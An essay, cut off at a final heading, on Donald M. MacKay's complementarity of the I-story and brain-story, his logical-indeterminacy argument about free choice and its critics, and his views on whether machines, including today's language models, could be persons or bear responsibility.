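# Donald M. MacKay on personal responsibility in a world of intelligent machines

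## MacKay, his essays and his two descriptions of a person

Donald M. MacKay (1922–1987) was a British physicist and brain scientist, and a Christian. He held that people remain answerable for their choices even if their brains are entirely mechanical. In his view, any person can be truly described in two ways, in terms of what the person sees, believes and decides, or in terms of nerve cells. Even a complete description of the nerve cells would not invalidate the description of what the person sees, believes and decides, and responsibility belongs to that description.

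MacKay came to brain research from engineering. After taking his degree at St Andrews in 1943, he joined an Admiralty radar group. In a recollection quoted in Haas's *Donald MacCrimmon MacKay (1922-1987)* (1992), he described working there on artificial sense organs for naval gun-directors and on circuits to guide ships, aircraft and missiles towards a goal. He then taught physics at King's College London and wrote a doctorate on analogue computing, in which a machine solves an equation using voltages that vary as the equation requires, rather than digits. The early digital computers were making headlines as "electronic brains". MacKay felt sure that "the brain, whatever it was, was not a digital computer", and wondering what it was instead led him into brain research. From 1949 he debated such matters at the Ratio Club, a London dining group of young scientists interested in cybernetics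 (the study of control and communication in animals and machines). Alan Turing was also a member. In 1960 MacKay moved to the University of Keele to build a department that combined physiology, psychology, physics and computer science. He gave the Gifford Lectures at Glasgow in the autumn of 1986, a few months before he died of cancer, and his widow Valerie edited them as *Behind the Eye* (1991).

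As a student, MacKay met defences of Christianity that relied on the limits of science. According to Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, MacKay found them so weak that his faith went into crisis. His faith recovered, but for the rest of his life he disliked the "God of the gaps", the habit of finding room for God wherever science has no explanation yet. He also refused to look for the human mind in such gaps.

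MacKay's *The Open Mind and Other Essays*, edited by Melvin Tinker, appeared in 1988, after his death. It collects pieces he wrote for different audiences over some thirty-five years, several of them revised or shortened, so an argument in it may be much older than the book. "Persons and Things" dates from 1950. The bibliography on the website of the American Scientific Affiliation, a society of Christians in science, gives the origins of the other essays that bear on responsibility. "Man as Observer-Predictor" was published in 1955, "Man as a Mechanism" in 1960, "Brain Research and Human Responsibility" in 1978 and "'Value-Free Knowledge'" in 1980. "Biblical Perspectives on Human Engineering", published in 1978, began as a conference paper in 1975. "Artificial Intelligence? A Christian Appraisal", which is abridged in the collection, was a paper for a conference of Christian mathematicians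 in 1985, and "Christian Priorities in Science" was a lecture at Oxford the same year.

Coghill finds that MacKay's philosophical ideas changed very little over four decades, so it is reasonable to read an essay from 1955 beside one from 1985. MacKay's picture of the brain did change. *An I Behind the Eye* (1992), a review of his Gifford Lectures, points to a late interest in randomness as a source of new ideas and in knowledge that people cannot put into words.

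### The I-story and the brain-story

In *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (1985), MacKay starts from the facts each of us knows in conscious experience, such as "I see-a-sheet-of-paper-before-me". He called a series of such reports (I see, I hear, I believe, I have decided) the I-story. An observer with good enough instruments could write a second account of the same person over the same period, describing nerve cells and their activity. MacKay called this the brain-story or, in some of his writings, the O-story, for "outside" or "observed". *Behind the Eye* has a table, which Coghill reproduces, that sets the two stories side by side, with "I feel" next to neural activity *a*, "I see" next to neural activity *b*, and so on down to "I believe".

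MacKay's word for the relation between the columns was complementarity. He borrowed it from physics and in 1958 gave it four conditions:

- both descriptions refer to the same thing;
- each can in principle be exhaustive, leaving none of the events unaccounted for;
- they make different assertions all the same;
- they do so because the conditions for using the terms of one exclude the terms of the other, so that each has to omit something significant that the other contains.

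The conditions rule out many pairs of descriptions. A sentence and its French translation fail the third condition because they assert the same thing. Two photographs of a house from different sides fail the second because neither shows the whole house.

A chemist could record the position and composition of every grain of chalk in a message on a blackboard, well enough for a stranger to reproduce the board exactly. The record would have no gaps, yet it would contain nothing about what the message was. Someone who reads the board takes the same chalk in a different way, without detecting any extra substance that the chemist missed. MacKay said that the chalk *embodies* the message, and he thought brain activity embodies mental activity in a comparable sense. Nobody can change the message without changing the chalk, though a fair amount of chalk can go missing before the message becomes unreadable.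 The same message could also have been embodied in ink or in the flashes of a ship's lamp.

Coghill has found a flaw in MacKay's analogy of a message chalked on a board, which is that the message can change while the chalk marks stay the same. "He's taken the set" means one thing at a tennis match and another in an antique shop, and a shopkeeper who is also watching the tennis could switch between the two meanings. This does less damage to MacKay's view of persons than it seems to, because the shopkeeper's brain presumably changes with the switch. But the example does expose a weak point in the analogy, since a message on a board needs a reader outside it, whereas a person's I-story includes its own reader. MacKay granted in 1960 that no analogy for being a person is perfect, and claimed only that this one is better than its rivals.

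One rival view placed the soul in the body like a charioteer, steering it by tugging at the brain. Brain research, though still limited, seemed to MacKay to show that the important control links in the brain form closed loops, with no loose ends for anything outside to pull. He also raised a logical objection in a 1951 paper on goal-seeking machines, which Norman (2004) discusses in *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay*. If some dots are arranged in a triangle, searching them one at a time for the "residence of triangularity" will fail. Concluding that there is no triangle would be as foolish as naming one dot as its seat. Anatomists who report no sign of a soul make the first mistake, and people who assign the soul to a particular organ make the second. MacKay thought it unnecessary, though not incoherent, to treat mind and body as two separate things, and he called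 his own position "duality without dualism".

On this view the mind does not cause events in the brain, because causes relate one event to another, and mind and brain, like the message and the chalk, are a single state of affairs under two descriptions. MacKay was not always so careful. In "Brain Research and Human Responsibility" he wrote that "mental activity determines brain activity by being embodied in it", which sounds rather as if the mind does act on the brain. Another of his examples, an analogue computer working on an equation, suggests a milder reading. Circuit theory accounts for every voltage in the machine, yet a different equation would need a different set-up. The equation determines the set-up in that sense, without exerting a force on any resistor. The comparison is limited, since an engineer reads the equation and does the wiring, and nobody does that for a brain.

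The other view MacKay opposed was that people are "nothing but" mechanisms, which he mocked as "nothing-buttery". In his example, a visitor finds two mathematicians arguing over a figure on a blackboard and cannot see the point, because there is nothing there but chalk. The visitor is right that there is only chalk on the board, but that doesn't make talk of angles unnecessary.

Some explanations do debunk, and MacKay needed a way to tell which. Coghill reports his example of the old belief that a child was born with a hare-lip because a hare had crossed the mother's path. Genetics debunks this belief because the genes would have produced the same lip without the hare. The chalk doesn't debunk the mathematicians' figure in this way, because if they had been discussing a different figure, the chalk would have had to lie differently. By this test, the brain-story doesn't debunk a person's decision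 either, because if the person had decided otherwise, the brain-story would have had to be different too.

"Man as Observer-Predictor" has the clearest bearing on responsibility. In it, MacKay separates three ways of dealing with people and things. The first is dialogue, where detachment is a hindrance. The second is taking part and watching at once, as a parent does when teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The third is that of the scientist, who tries to predict while disturbing as little as possible and needs a vocabulary suited to that detachment. Predicting without disturbing is harder with people than with billiard balls, because people who know they are being observed may change what they do.

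Some questions can be answered in one vocabulary but not the other. MacKay illustrated this with an advertising sign made of electric lamps. An electrician can explain why lamp 57 is out, but can't help if the sign works perfectly and the statement on it is false, even though the sign consists entirely of lamps and wiring. MacKay concluded that questions about responsibility can likewise be answered "only in the language systems of decision, choice and responsibility".

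A determinist will reply that whether anyone really has choices is the point in dispute, and that we can't prove people have choices just by having a language for describing them. MacKay left room for this reply by allowing that the two languages are not wholly independent, since something must be true in one for something to be true in the other. Complementarity shows only that a full brain-story does not by itself make the I-story false, which is not enough to establish that the I-story is true.

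### "Man as a Mechanism"

MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, told a Christian audience that it did not need to prove that the brain defies physical explanation. Christians in the previous century had fought the biochemists over whether chemistry could explain life, and he did not want them to repeat the mistake with brain science. He also thought the Bible did not require such a proof, since its writers describe human beings as dust and use "flesh" almost interchangeably with "person". He said the real battle for the mind concerned manipulation, the readiness of some people to treat others as things, which he considered separate from anything a physiologist might discover. This separation seems right, since someone can accept a fully physical explanation of the brain and still refuse to manipulate anyone, and belief in an immaterial soul has never reliably kept people from manipulating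 others.

MacKay openly discussed the evidence from brain science. Surgeons could by then stimulate the brain of a patient who was awake under local anaesthetic. When they placed the electrode in one spot, the patient's hand moved, and the patient, when asked why, would answer "I didn't – it moved itself". In another spot, the current made the patient say "I'm thirsty". MacKay remarked that in such cases the patient accepts into his personality an event that the experimenter has fed into his brain. He drew no further conclusion, but the second case is awkward for anyone who relies on the I-story, because the patient's report of thirst is sincere and corresponds to activity in his brain, even though the experimenter's electrode caused it.

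MacKay did not rank the I-story above the brain-story either. He held that what a person says from the inside may be "as important and valid" as what the scientist says from the outside, and he pointed out that he had chosen "as" over "more". If a tumour is producing hallucinations, the brain-story is the one that counts, because a surgeon can act on it. When the brain is working normally and the person faces a decision, the sensible language to use is that of decision and responsibility. MacKay's example of someone who confuses the two is the little girl who said "It ain't my fault, it's my glands".

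Complementarity alone cannot explain the contrast between the tumour and the glands, because both descriptions are available in both cases. The patient with the tumour has an I-story, and the girl has glands. MacKay distinguishes the cases on the ground that something has gone wrong with the patient's brain, but he does not say in the talk where going wrong begins.

He also declined to rely on quantum physics. Physicists cannot predict how two electrons will scatter after a collision, and some writers hoped that this kind of unpredictability left room for free will. In the discussion afterwards, MacKay agreed that brain cells might sometimes be physically indeterminate to a significant extent, but said that such "noise" was the wrong kind of indeterminacy for attributing personal responsibility. He used a separate argument, logical indeterminacy, to answer the worry that a scientist with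 a complete brain-story would know the truth about a decision before the person had made it. He argued that there is no complete prediction of a choice that the chooser would be bound to accept as inevitable before making it.

### Alexander's objection, and Bedau's

The philosopher Peter Alexander attacked complementarity in the journal *Mind* in 1956, with science and religion as his main example. Alexander's argument, as Norman sets it out, is a dilemma. If two descriptions deal with the same features of a situation, each should translate into the other, and in theory we need only one. If each deals with features the other cannot, we need both, but we have then admitted that there are things science cannot deal with. Alexander thought MacKay switched between these answers to get the advantages of both. He said it would be simpler and more honest to admit that science cannot deal with everything.

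MacKay replied the following year that Alexander was wrong to treat a situation as a bundle of separate features to be divided between descriptions. He argued that the two descriptions share a pattern of events in space and time, and that each can cover every event while omitting an aspect of the whole. He compared them to projections of a solid figure. A projection straight down on to a horizontal plane includes every point of the figure but loses its height. A projection on to a vertical plane also includes every point, and it shows the height.

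This answers the dilemma as Alexander put it, because it shows that a description can be exhaustive in one sense and incomplete in another. It helps less with persons, because nobody can yet combine a brain-story and an I-story the way anyone who knows some geometry can combine the two projections to recover the solid. Coghill classes the projections as a different kind of complementarity, since they are on the same level, whereas the message is on a higher level than the chalk, and the mind on a higher level than the brain. MacKay conceded that calling two descriptions complementary does not guarantee that either is correct.

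In 1974 Hugo Bedau published an objection to MacKay's use of the word "complementarity". The physicist Niels Bohr had made it famous as a name for the relation between the wave and particle pictures of matter, and Bedau suspected MacKay of trading on its prestige while changing its meaning. MacKay allowed any number of complementary descriptions, for instance, whereas Bohr's came in pairs. MacKay answered that his was a logical notion that did not depend on quantum theory, and referred readers to his four conditions. He agreed that the term is empty unless we can say what would make two statements *not* complementary. The association with Bohr continued to cause trouble, and he eventually gave up the word. *Donald M. MacKay and the 1986 Glasgow Gifford Lectures* records that it appears nowhere in *Behind the Eye*, where he uses the terms "I-story" and "brain-story" instead.

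## Why a mechanical brain does not excuse the person who chooses

MacKay set out his argument for logical indeterminacy in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice", published in *Mind* in 1960. He began with what he called the "stock argument" against free will, which Norman quotes. According to this argument, if physical causes wholly determine my brain processes, and my decisions can be inferred from those processes, then a fully informed observer could know what I will choose before I choose it. My impression of freedom is therefore an illusion, due to my ignorance of the facts.

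MacKay thought nobody knew whether the brain is deterministic, but he granted both premises for the sake of argument and denied that the conclusion follows from them. Many defenders of free will instead attack one of the premises.

MacKay's reason came from a puzzle he had put to the Ratio Club, in 1952 he thought. He imagined an instrument, the "cerebroscope", with which people could inspect any part of their own brains. If they inspected the part that handles vision, looking at the display would change what it showed, much as a microphone howls in front of its own loudspeaker. A written description would avoid that problem, but it would not help with the part of the brain that embodies what the person believes, because believing the description means acquiring a new belief.

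Coghill puts the point in symbols. Let *B* be a complete description of the part of my brain that embodies my beliefs. If I come to believe *B*, I gain a belief that *B* leaves out, so *B* is out of date. Adding the missing belief gives a longer description, but believing the longer description changes my brain again. This problem is peculiar to beliefs, which MacKay contrasts with breathing in *Man as a Mechanism*. Reading a description of my breathing may excite me and make me breathe faster, but a scientist could calculate that effect and give me a description that my breathing would match once I had read it.

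### Anna and the tea

MacKay's example was a choice between porridge and prunes. The argument works the same way if Anna is choosing between tea and coffee, and an observer with complete knowledge of her brain state and unlimited powers of calculation predicts tea.

If the observer keeps quiet, Anna chooses tea and the prediction is correct. MacKay fully accepted this in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* Other onlookers would also be right to believe the prediction, and Anna can check it afterwards and agree that it was sound.

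If the observer tells Anna the prediction before she chooses, her brain is no longer in the state the observer used to calculate it. She may still choose tea, but the calculation gives her no reason to think she must. MacKay says the prediction has become "merely an invitation to choose how to act".

An observer can sometimes allow in advance for the effect of telling Anna the prediction. With only two drinks on offer, the observer can work out what she would do if told "tea" and what she would do if told "coffee". If she always does the opposite, neither announcement will come true. But if she is agreeable, the observer can announce "tea", and she will believe it and have tea. MacKay was therefore too pessimistic in the porridge essay, where he thought this hopeless because the observer would have to allow for the effects of allowing for the effects, and so on for ever.

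MacKay had a better answer to this case, which Coghill reports. He agreed that Anna would be right to believe the prediction. But the observer calculated it on the assumption that she would believe it. If she rejects it, her brain is not in the state that the observer assumed, and she has made no mistake. The prediction therefore lacks what MacKay called an "unconditional claim" to her assent. MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, illustrated the term with an eclipse. Anyone who accepts the theory and data of astronomy is committed to the predicted date, because the eclipse will come whatever anyone believes. Anna can accept all of the observer's brain science without being committed to the prediction about tea.

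The silent observer can predict Anna's choice, but MacKay argued that she is not ignorant of anything when she treats it as open, because no complete prediction exists that she ought to believe but has not heard. His claim is easily mistaken for the claim that people are free because nobody can predict them. The critic J. McDermott titled his 1972 paper "I'm free because I know that I don't yet know what I am going to do?" As early as 1953, in a reply that Norman quotes, MacKay regretted having stressed unpredictability, which he thought less important than "other criteria for determining responsibility".

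The argument is about complete descriptions of the brain, so it may not apply to cruder predictions. Suppose Anna has had tea every morning for forty years. The observer could predict her choice twice, first assuming that she believes the prediction and then assuming that she rejects it, and get tea both times. Anna would then have about as much reason to accept the bare statement "Anna will choose tea" as to accept the predicted date of an eclipse. MacKay allowed for something like this in *The Clockwork Image* (1974), writing that a sufficiently vague description of someone's brain might have almost as strong a claim to that person's assent as to an onlooker's. Yet nobody would say that Anna is less responsible for choosing tea because her preference is so firm.

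Coghill raised a harder case with MacKay after one of the Gifford Lectures. In the Gospels, Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny him, and Peter does so within hours. MacKay's only response was to compare this with a parent who encourages a child by saying that the child will win a race. The comparison is poor because the parent's forecast is meant to help the child win. Peter heard the prediction beforehand and Christians have still held him responsible for the denial, so a person can be responsible for an act that was foretold.

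### From an open choice to an answerable one

In "Man as a Mechanism", MacKay says a person facing a decision would be right to believe that there is a decision to make, that it will not be made unless he makes it, and that he will be responsible for how he makes it. The argument about Anna supports the first two beliefs but does not by itself support the third, because a choice might be open for the chooser and it might still be unfair to blame anyone for it.

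MacKay argued that if the state of my brain before a choice reflects what I am thinking, we should expect a rational decision to be closely connected to that state. A break in the connection would make the choice look irrational. In the porridge essay, MacKay suggests that the connection might even fix responsibility more firmly, because it would guarantee that the "you" who chooses is the same "you" who weighed the pros and cons.

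For the same reason, MacKay would not base responsibility on quantum events in the brain. The physicist Arthur Eddington had suggested that atomic unpredictability might sometimes build up enough to make decisions unpredictable. MacKay expected any such events to produce "a new and unbidden idea" in the imagination, or to affect which facts came to mind during a difficult decision. If anything, he thought, they would make us feel less responsible. He called the appeal to indeterminacy immoral as well as misguided, because it would deny people responsibility for choices, including good ones, that they have a right to claim as their own.

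An epileptic convulsion does not come from a decision at all, and neither does the tremor of Parkinson's disease. MacKay's test for involuntary acts was whether someone could write down a prediction and offer it to the person, who would have no power to help or hinder its fulfilment. A sneeze that has gone far enough is involuntary by this test, and so is a knee-jerk. He ended up with three classes of activity, which may overlap:

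| Class | Physically determined? | Could a valid prediction be offered to the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | Yes | Yes |
| Voluntary | Possibly | No |
| Spontaneous | No | No |

"Free and responsible" acts, he thought, fit comfortably in the voluntary class, so defenders of responsibility have no stake in whether physics is deterministic.

The test works well for convulsions and sneezes, but less well for people who decide while something is wrong with them. A man who washes his hands forty times a day because he is terrified of germs makes a decision each time, and a complete description of his brain would go out of date if he believed it, just as Anna's would. A four-year-old's choices are open in the same sense. We excuse both, at least partly, and logical indeterminacy cannot explain why.

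MacKay recognised excuses of this kind. The philosopher John Watkins asked him about a device that intervenes in a person's brain to block a course of action. According to Coghill, MacKay replied that the person would have diminished responsibility and that whoever was doing the manipulating would bear the rest. That verdict is sensible, but it depends on where the decision came from. The manipulated person could no more be given a complete, binding prediction than anyone else, so the impossibility of such a prediction cannot explain why that person is less responsible. MacKay's account of responsibility therefore depends mostly on the weighing of pros and cons, which the compulsive hand-washer, the small child and the manipulated person cannot do properly.

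### Williams and Watkins: can a truth hold for one person and not another?

MacKay said that a truth is something anyone would be right to believe. Anna would be wrong to believe the silent observer's prediction, so he concluded that it cannot simply be true, even though the observer is right to believe it. He compared this "logical relativity" with Einstein's physics and distinguished it from the view that truth is a matter of opinion.

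C. J. F. Williams objected in the journal *Analysis* in 1960 that a statement can be true for everybody even if one person cannot consistently believe it. Anna, for example, cannot consistently believe the statement "Anna is mistaken in thinking that it is raining", yet it may be true. MacKay answered that Anna's difficulty comes from an error she has already made and can later admit, whereas the chooser who does not believe the observer's prediction has made no error. He also offered to call the prediction "valid" for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for the chooser, and to reserve "true" for statements that hold for everyone.

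In a second note, Williams still objected that MacKay had confused a logical impossibility with a causal one. Anna can say afterwards, "Provided I had not heard of this, I would have been certain to have tea", and in Williams's view this is exactly what the observer believed beforehand. She could not have accepted it earlier only because hearing it would have upset the data. Williams seems right that the result does not follow from logic alone. It also needs the premise that brain activity embodies belief, so that no one can acquire a belief without a change in the brain. But the stock argument also needs a close tie between brain and decision, so its defenders cannot easily object to that premise.

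In 1971, Watkins agreed with MacKay that the choice was undetermined but disliked the idea of a statement that is true only for some people. He proposed building the conditions into the prediction, so that it reads "If nobody tells Anna, and nothing else interferes, she will have tea." Everyone, including Anna, can accept this version. MacKay replied that adding conditions, however many, cannot settle in advance what Anna should believe about her own choice, because she settles that by making up her mind.

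In the same reply he conceded that the chooser has no reason to deny that the distant observers have a correct prediction. A chooser who claimed the power to falsify their secret expectations "would be deluding himself". Anna can therefore believe that a sealed envelope contains the right answer, but she would no longer be bound by that answer if she were told it.

Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, sides with Watkins and concludes that the openness is only Anna's ignorance. He sees no reason why a calculation should not include the effects of its own announcement. He admits that this is an intuition, and the case of the contrary Anna shows that such a calculation will sometimes fail. Where it succeeds, MacKay can still say that she would not be mistaken to reject the announcement. The sealed envelope is better evidence for Fink's view, since it contains a fact about Anna's future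 that other people know and she does not. MacKay was right that this differs from ordinary ignorance, which can be cured by telling the person the fact, but it is harder to agree with him that it is not ignorance at all.

### Hasker: a test that every decision passes

William Hasker, who thought determinism and responsibility incompatible, criticized MacKay in the *Christian Scholar's Review* in 1978. He proposed that the observer start with a rough prediction, calculate the effect of telling Anna, correct the prediction, and repeat until the corrections become negligible. The observer will also have calculated that Anna will believe the result. It is then pointless to say that she would not be mistaken to reject it, because her brain cannot reject it.

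In his reply, "Responsible Mechanism or Responsible Agent?", MacKay argued that the strength of the prediction's claim on Anna depends on whether its basis would be equally sound if she did not believe it, not on what she is able to believe. He added that a physiologist's success in predicting behaviour without mentioning her reasons does not show that her reasons had no effect.

Hasker replied that this made the objection stronger. If the brain is a mechanism, then by MacKay's own reasoning no detailed prediction could ever meet his standard, so saying that none does is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever the facts. The claim that someone is free and responsible is not a tautology, so it cannot follow from one.

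The objection is partly unfair, since MacKay's standard does separate choices from sneezes, which happen whether or not we believe they will. But Hasker is nearly right about decisions. Any creature with beliefs embodied in its brain will meet the standard whenever it decides anything, so meeting it cannot show that a particular decision was free. Coghill adds that MacKay's own definition of freedom requires the chooser to be able to falsify the prediction, which Anna cannot do if the observer has correctly calculated that she will believe it and act on it.

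### Coghill: what does "inevitable" mean?

Coghill's main criticism is that MacKay commits a fallacy known since the Middle Ages. Let *B* be the state of Anna's brain and *A* her choosing tea, and let □ mean "necessarily", or "in every possible world". Determinism gives us □(*B* → *A*), which means that in every possible world where *B* holds, *A* holds too. It does not give us *B* → □*A*, which means that if *B* holds, *A* is itself necessary. Coghill thinks MacKay needs the second formula when he says that the outcome is inevitable for the observer but not for Anna. With only the first, her choice is not strictly inevitable for anyone, so the contrast between Anna and the observer disappears.

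MacKay's 1970 definition offers him a defence. Under it, a claim to unconditional assent is relative to the theory and data on which it rests, and the theory and data need not have such a claim themselves. An eclipse is "inevitable" in this sense without occurring in every possible world. His contrast between Anna and the observer can be put in the same terms without the stronger formula.

Coghill's repair separates two possible worlds. In one, nobody tells Anna anything, *B* holds, and tea follows. In the other, the observer tells her about *B*, so her brain is no longer in state *B*. □(*B* → *A*) implies nothing about tea when *B* is absent, so Coghill concludes that tea and not-tea are both possible and that her future is open.

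The repair has two weaknesses. First, when Anna hears the prediction, her brain changes from state *B* to another state, and if determinism holds, that state has a definite outcome too. The outcome is not open just because it cannot be deduced from *B*. Second, Coghill accepts that if nobody tells Anna the prediction, it is inevitable for everyone, including her. People make almost all their choices without hearing such a prediction, so the repair secures openness only for the few who do hear one. MacKay's own version at least applied to ordinary choices, because it concerned what Anna would be right to believe *if* someone told her.

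### The consequence argument

In 1975 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen published an argument that has shaped the debate ever since. If determinism is true, the state of the world in the remote past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens now. Nobody can do anything about the remote past or the laws, so nobody can do anything about what they settle, including Anna's tea.

MacKay's argument does not answer van Inwagen's. The standard argument relied on an observer who knows the outcome, and MacKay showed that such knowledge could not bind the chooser. Van Inwagen's argument involves no observer and would be just as strong if no one could ever predict anything. It concerns what Anna can do rather than what she ought to believe.

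MacKay's porridge essay suggests a different answer. He says that you have the power to falsify the silent observer's prediction, and that the observer "is only denying you the opportunity". This is hard to reconcile with his later remark to Watkins about deluding oneself, unless "power" means a general ability. Some recent defenders of free will distinguish such an ability from the opportunity to use it. A mandolin player locked in a room without a mandolin can still play the mandolin, in one ordinary sense of "can". In that sense Anna can choose coffee even when the past has settled that she will choose tea, and if she is contrary, she would prove it by choosing coffee when told she will choose tea. Critics reply that a player with crippling stage fright may have both the skill and the instrument and still be unable to play.

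Other philosophers give up the requirement that a responsible person could have done otherwise. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza allow that van Inwagen may be right about the ability to do otherwise. In their view, responsibility depends instead on whether the process behind an action is the person's own and responds to reasons, including moral ones. Coghill finds their view broadly consistent with MacKay's. It would also explain why the hand-washer has an excuse and the lifelong tea-drinker does not need one.

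## Who answers for what a machine does

MacKay accepted that if people can be responsible even though their brains are mechanisms, then being a mechanism does not by itself prevent a machine from being responsible. He thought that no computer of his day embodied anyone who could answer for anything, but that a different kind of machine might one day embody someone who could.

MacKay had a test for responsibility as early as November 1952, when he spoke to the Victoria Institute, a Christian society in London. In *From Mechanism to Mind*, MacKay (1953) advises us to ask "was the act the outcome of a decision?" rather than whether it had a physical cause. A man whose arm jerks against his will can answer no, but a man who deliberately hits someone has to answer yes, whatever a physiologist finds in his brain. Before we can apply this test to a machine, we have to know whether the machine embodies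 anyone who can decide.

### Bloggs and Joe

In the same talk, MacKay answered the jibe that a mass of wireless valves could never fall in love by pointing out that a mass of nerve cells can't either, since it is people who do. MacKay (1985) makes the same point about thinking in *Machines, Brains, and Persons*. Thinking belongs to the I-story, so saying that a computer thinks is as much a misuse of words as saying that a brain does. We can still ask whether a machine could embody someone's thinking in the way a brain does.

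For the typical program of 1985, MacKay's answer was no, and he argued for it by describing an actor. When Bill Bloggs plays Macbeth, the audience sees and hears Macbeth, but only one person is there. MacKay then makes Bloggs a secret agent who hates classical music and capitalists and has a thriving family. His cover identity, Joe, is a conservative bachelor who loves the classics. Bloggs can respond in character to whatever comes up without a script, so people who meet Joe form a definite impression of him. Joe has a personality, but he is not an extra member of the human population.

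MacKay thought the same of a machine that acts a part, if rules dictate the whole performance. The computerised psychotherapist ELIZA, written in the 1960s, fits his description well. *Does Artificial Intelligence Threaten Genuine Faith?* (Clarke, 1982) describes how ELIZA picks out key words in what the user types and selects a suitable response. It has a recognisable manner, but nothing about how it works suggests that anyone is listening.

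MacKay made the same point in reply to Alan Turing, who knew him from the Ratio Club. In 1950 Turing had proposed a test in which people exchange typed messages with a hidden partner and try to tell whether it is a machine. MacKay answered that a satisfying exchange of messages doesn't prove that an artificial person is real, just as a child's meeting with Santa Claus in a toy shop doesn't prove that Santa Claus is real.

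That is a good reply to anyone who treats conversation as proof of consciousness, but Turing claimed less. He offered his test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, and he observed that we have no proof of one another's consciousness either. MacKay had similarly warned in 1952 that anyone who devised a strict test to exclude the machine might "deprive himself also of consciousness" in the eyes of everyone else.

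The story of Bloggs also proves less than MacKay needed. It shows that when Bloggs plays Joe, there is still only one person there. We can't use it to learn whether there is anyone behind a computer's performance, because Bloggs is just as conscious when he plays Joe as when he is at home. MacKay needed a separate reason to think that nobody is behind the computer's performance, and he found one in how the computer selects its next action.

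### Rules and experiments

A digital program follows a rule at each point where it could go more than one way. A slide rule instead multiplies by adding lengths. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale along another to add a length proportional to log 2 to one proportional to log 3. Since log 2 + log 3 = log 6, the combined length ends at the mark for 6. The slide rule contains no list of products. In MacKay's terms, it makes a physical experiment. A rule may determine which experiment to make, but the outcome depends on "an appeal to the real world", and he held that no finite set of rules is completely equivalent to such an appeal.

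MacKay thought the brain worked by experiment too. A nerve cell's probability of firing varies continuously with the timing and layout of hundreds or thousands of incoming signals. Specifying the state of a group of cells would therefore require both a list of the ones that are firing and a vast, constantly changing table of conditional probabilities, such as the probability that C will happen if A happens but B does not.

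In 1952 MacKay had described a machine that used such probabilities to write English. It has 5,000 keys, each printing a whole word, and at first it strikes them at random. The builder then makes the chance of each word depend on the words before it, so that names of foods become more likely after "eaten my". Calculating these chances by hand would take an enormous amount of work, so MacKay suggested that the machine could learn them. A teacher could sit beside it, as one would with a child, and signal when its output made sense, or the machine could extract its own corrections from a large supply of English text.

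From 1951, when he published "Mindlike Behaviour in Artefacts", MacKay argued that a suitably designed machine could in principle meet any test of mindlike behaviour that anyone could specify. He reasoned that anyone who specifies such a test exactly has in effect specified a mechanism that can pass it. He did not conclude that the machine would be a person. He doubted that anyone understood human personality well enough to list everything a machine would need to be a person, and he gave the old Scots verdict of "Not proven" on whether one could ever be fully human.

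H. Martyn Cundy, commenting on the talk, thought this conclusion self-evident, since one could simply record everything in a real person's life and play it back. MacKay replied that a recording cannot hold a conversation. If Cundy asked it a question, he would hear an answer someone had once given to a different question. Gordon Barnes raised a harder problem. He imagined a series of machines running from MacKay's down to a thermostat, or even a cork bobbing on water, and said that we must either credit the cork with a mind or say where in the series minds begin. MacKay answered that we can tell a beard from a bare chin without knowing at which hair a beard begins. This answers the demand for a sharp boundary, but we don't know what would make one of Barnes's machines conscious in the way we know what makes up a beard.

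MacKay's distinction between rules and experiments is also too weak to show that no conscious person is present in a machine. Clarke, who defends MacKay's 1952 conclusions, points out that a digital computer can simulate any process that someone can specify as a series of logical steps. MacKay could reply that a physical process is not such a series and that a simulation only approximates it. But digital computers multiply more accurately than slide rules, and they can imitate a noisy process with random numbers. It is hard to see why the remaining difference should decide whether a conscious person is present, and in 1985 MacKay did not explain why.

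### The level that weighs goals

MacKay's account of how an intelligent agent is organised bears on responsibility. A thermostat has a goal, the temperature on its dial, but someone else sets the dial. In the agent MacKay describes, one level uses feedback from the senses to choose between courses of action. A supervisory level above it selects the goals and decides which take priority when they conflict. If the supervisory level could also represent and evaluate itself, including its own way of evaluating, the system's behaviour would show many of the features we take as evidence of self-consciousness.

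MacKay suggested that in human beings this self-supervising system may have to be working for us to have any experience at all, though he did not say that a machine of this kind must be conscious. Damage to fairly small structures deep in the brain can make a patient unconscious, whereas surgeons can remove large areas of the outer brain and leave the patient conscious, though without some senses or movements. MacKay also considered patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Each half can pursue its own goals, and the two can even hold a simple dialogue. But he saw no sign that the topmost level had divided, which counts against treating such a patient as two people.

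MacKay's account of human responsibility depends mostly on the weighing of pros and cons, which is close to selecting goals and settling conflicts between them. It seems to follow, though he does not say so, that a machine whose goals all come from people is a poor candidate for blame, however cleverly it pursues them.

MacKay called it "a genuinely open question" whether an artificial system could be the brain of a conscious person, and saw "no technical reason to deny (or to assert)" that it could. Because nature already builds conscious people by a genetic program, he thought that using rules to build a machine need not prevent it from embodying someone, even if using rules to run it does.

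Some Christians objected that only God can create human beings. MacKay replied that they were confusing creation with procreation, which God has licensed people to do. He argued that parents who understood every step of the process and chose their child's characteristics by genetic engineering would still be procreating, and so would anyone who made a conscious person by more artificial means. In 1952 he had seen no specifically Christian objection to a body made of copper instead of protoplasm.

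### Are language models role-players?

Like the word machine of 1952, today's language models learn from text how likely each word, or piece of a word, is to follow the ones before it. The comparison with acting has also returned. In 2023 Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Nature* that we think of a chatbot as role-playing a character. In 2025, in *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch warned that millions of users would mistake such role-play for humanlike consciousness. He also thinks that AI might achieve some profoundly alien form of consciousness. Both could be true, because a character can be as unreal as Joe whether or not something conscious is playing it.

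MacKay would probably have classed a language model as a rule-follower, because digital arithmetic determines the probability of each possible next word and the program then draws one. But nobody wrote those rules as a part to perform, and the developers cannot tell from the numbers what the model will say. There is also some evidence of self-monitoring. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, artificially activated the internal pattern for a particular concept in its Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, though this ability is far short of evaluating one's own goals. The role-player description therefore fits the character the user talks to, but leaves open whether the model embodies anyone.

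### Makers and users

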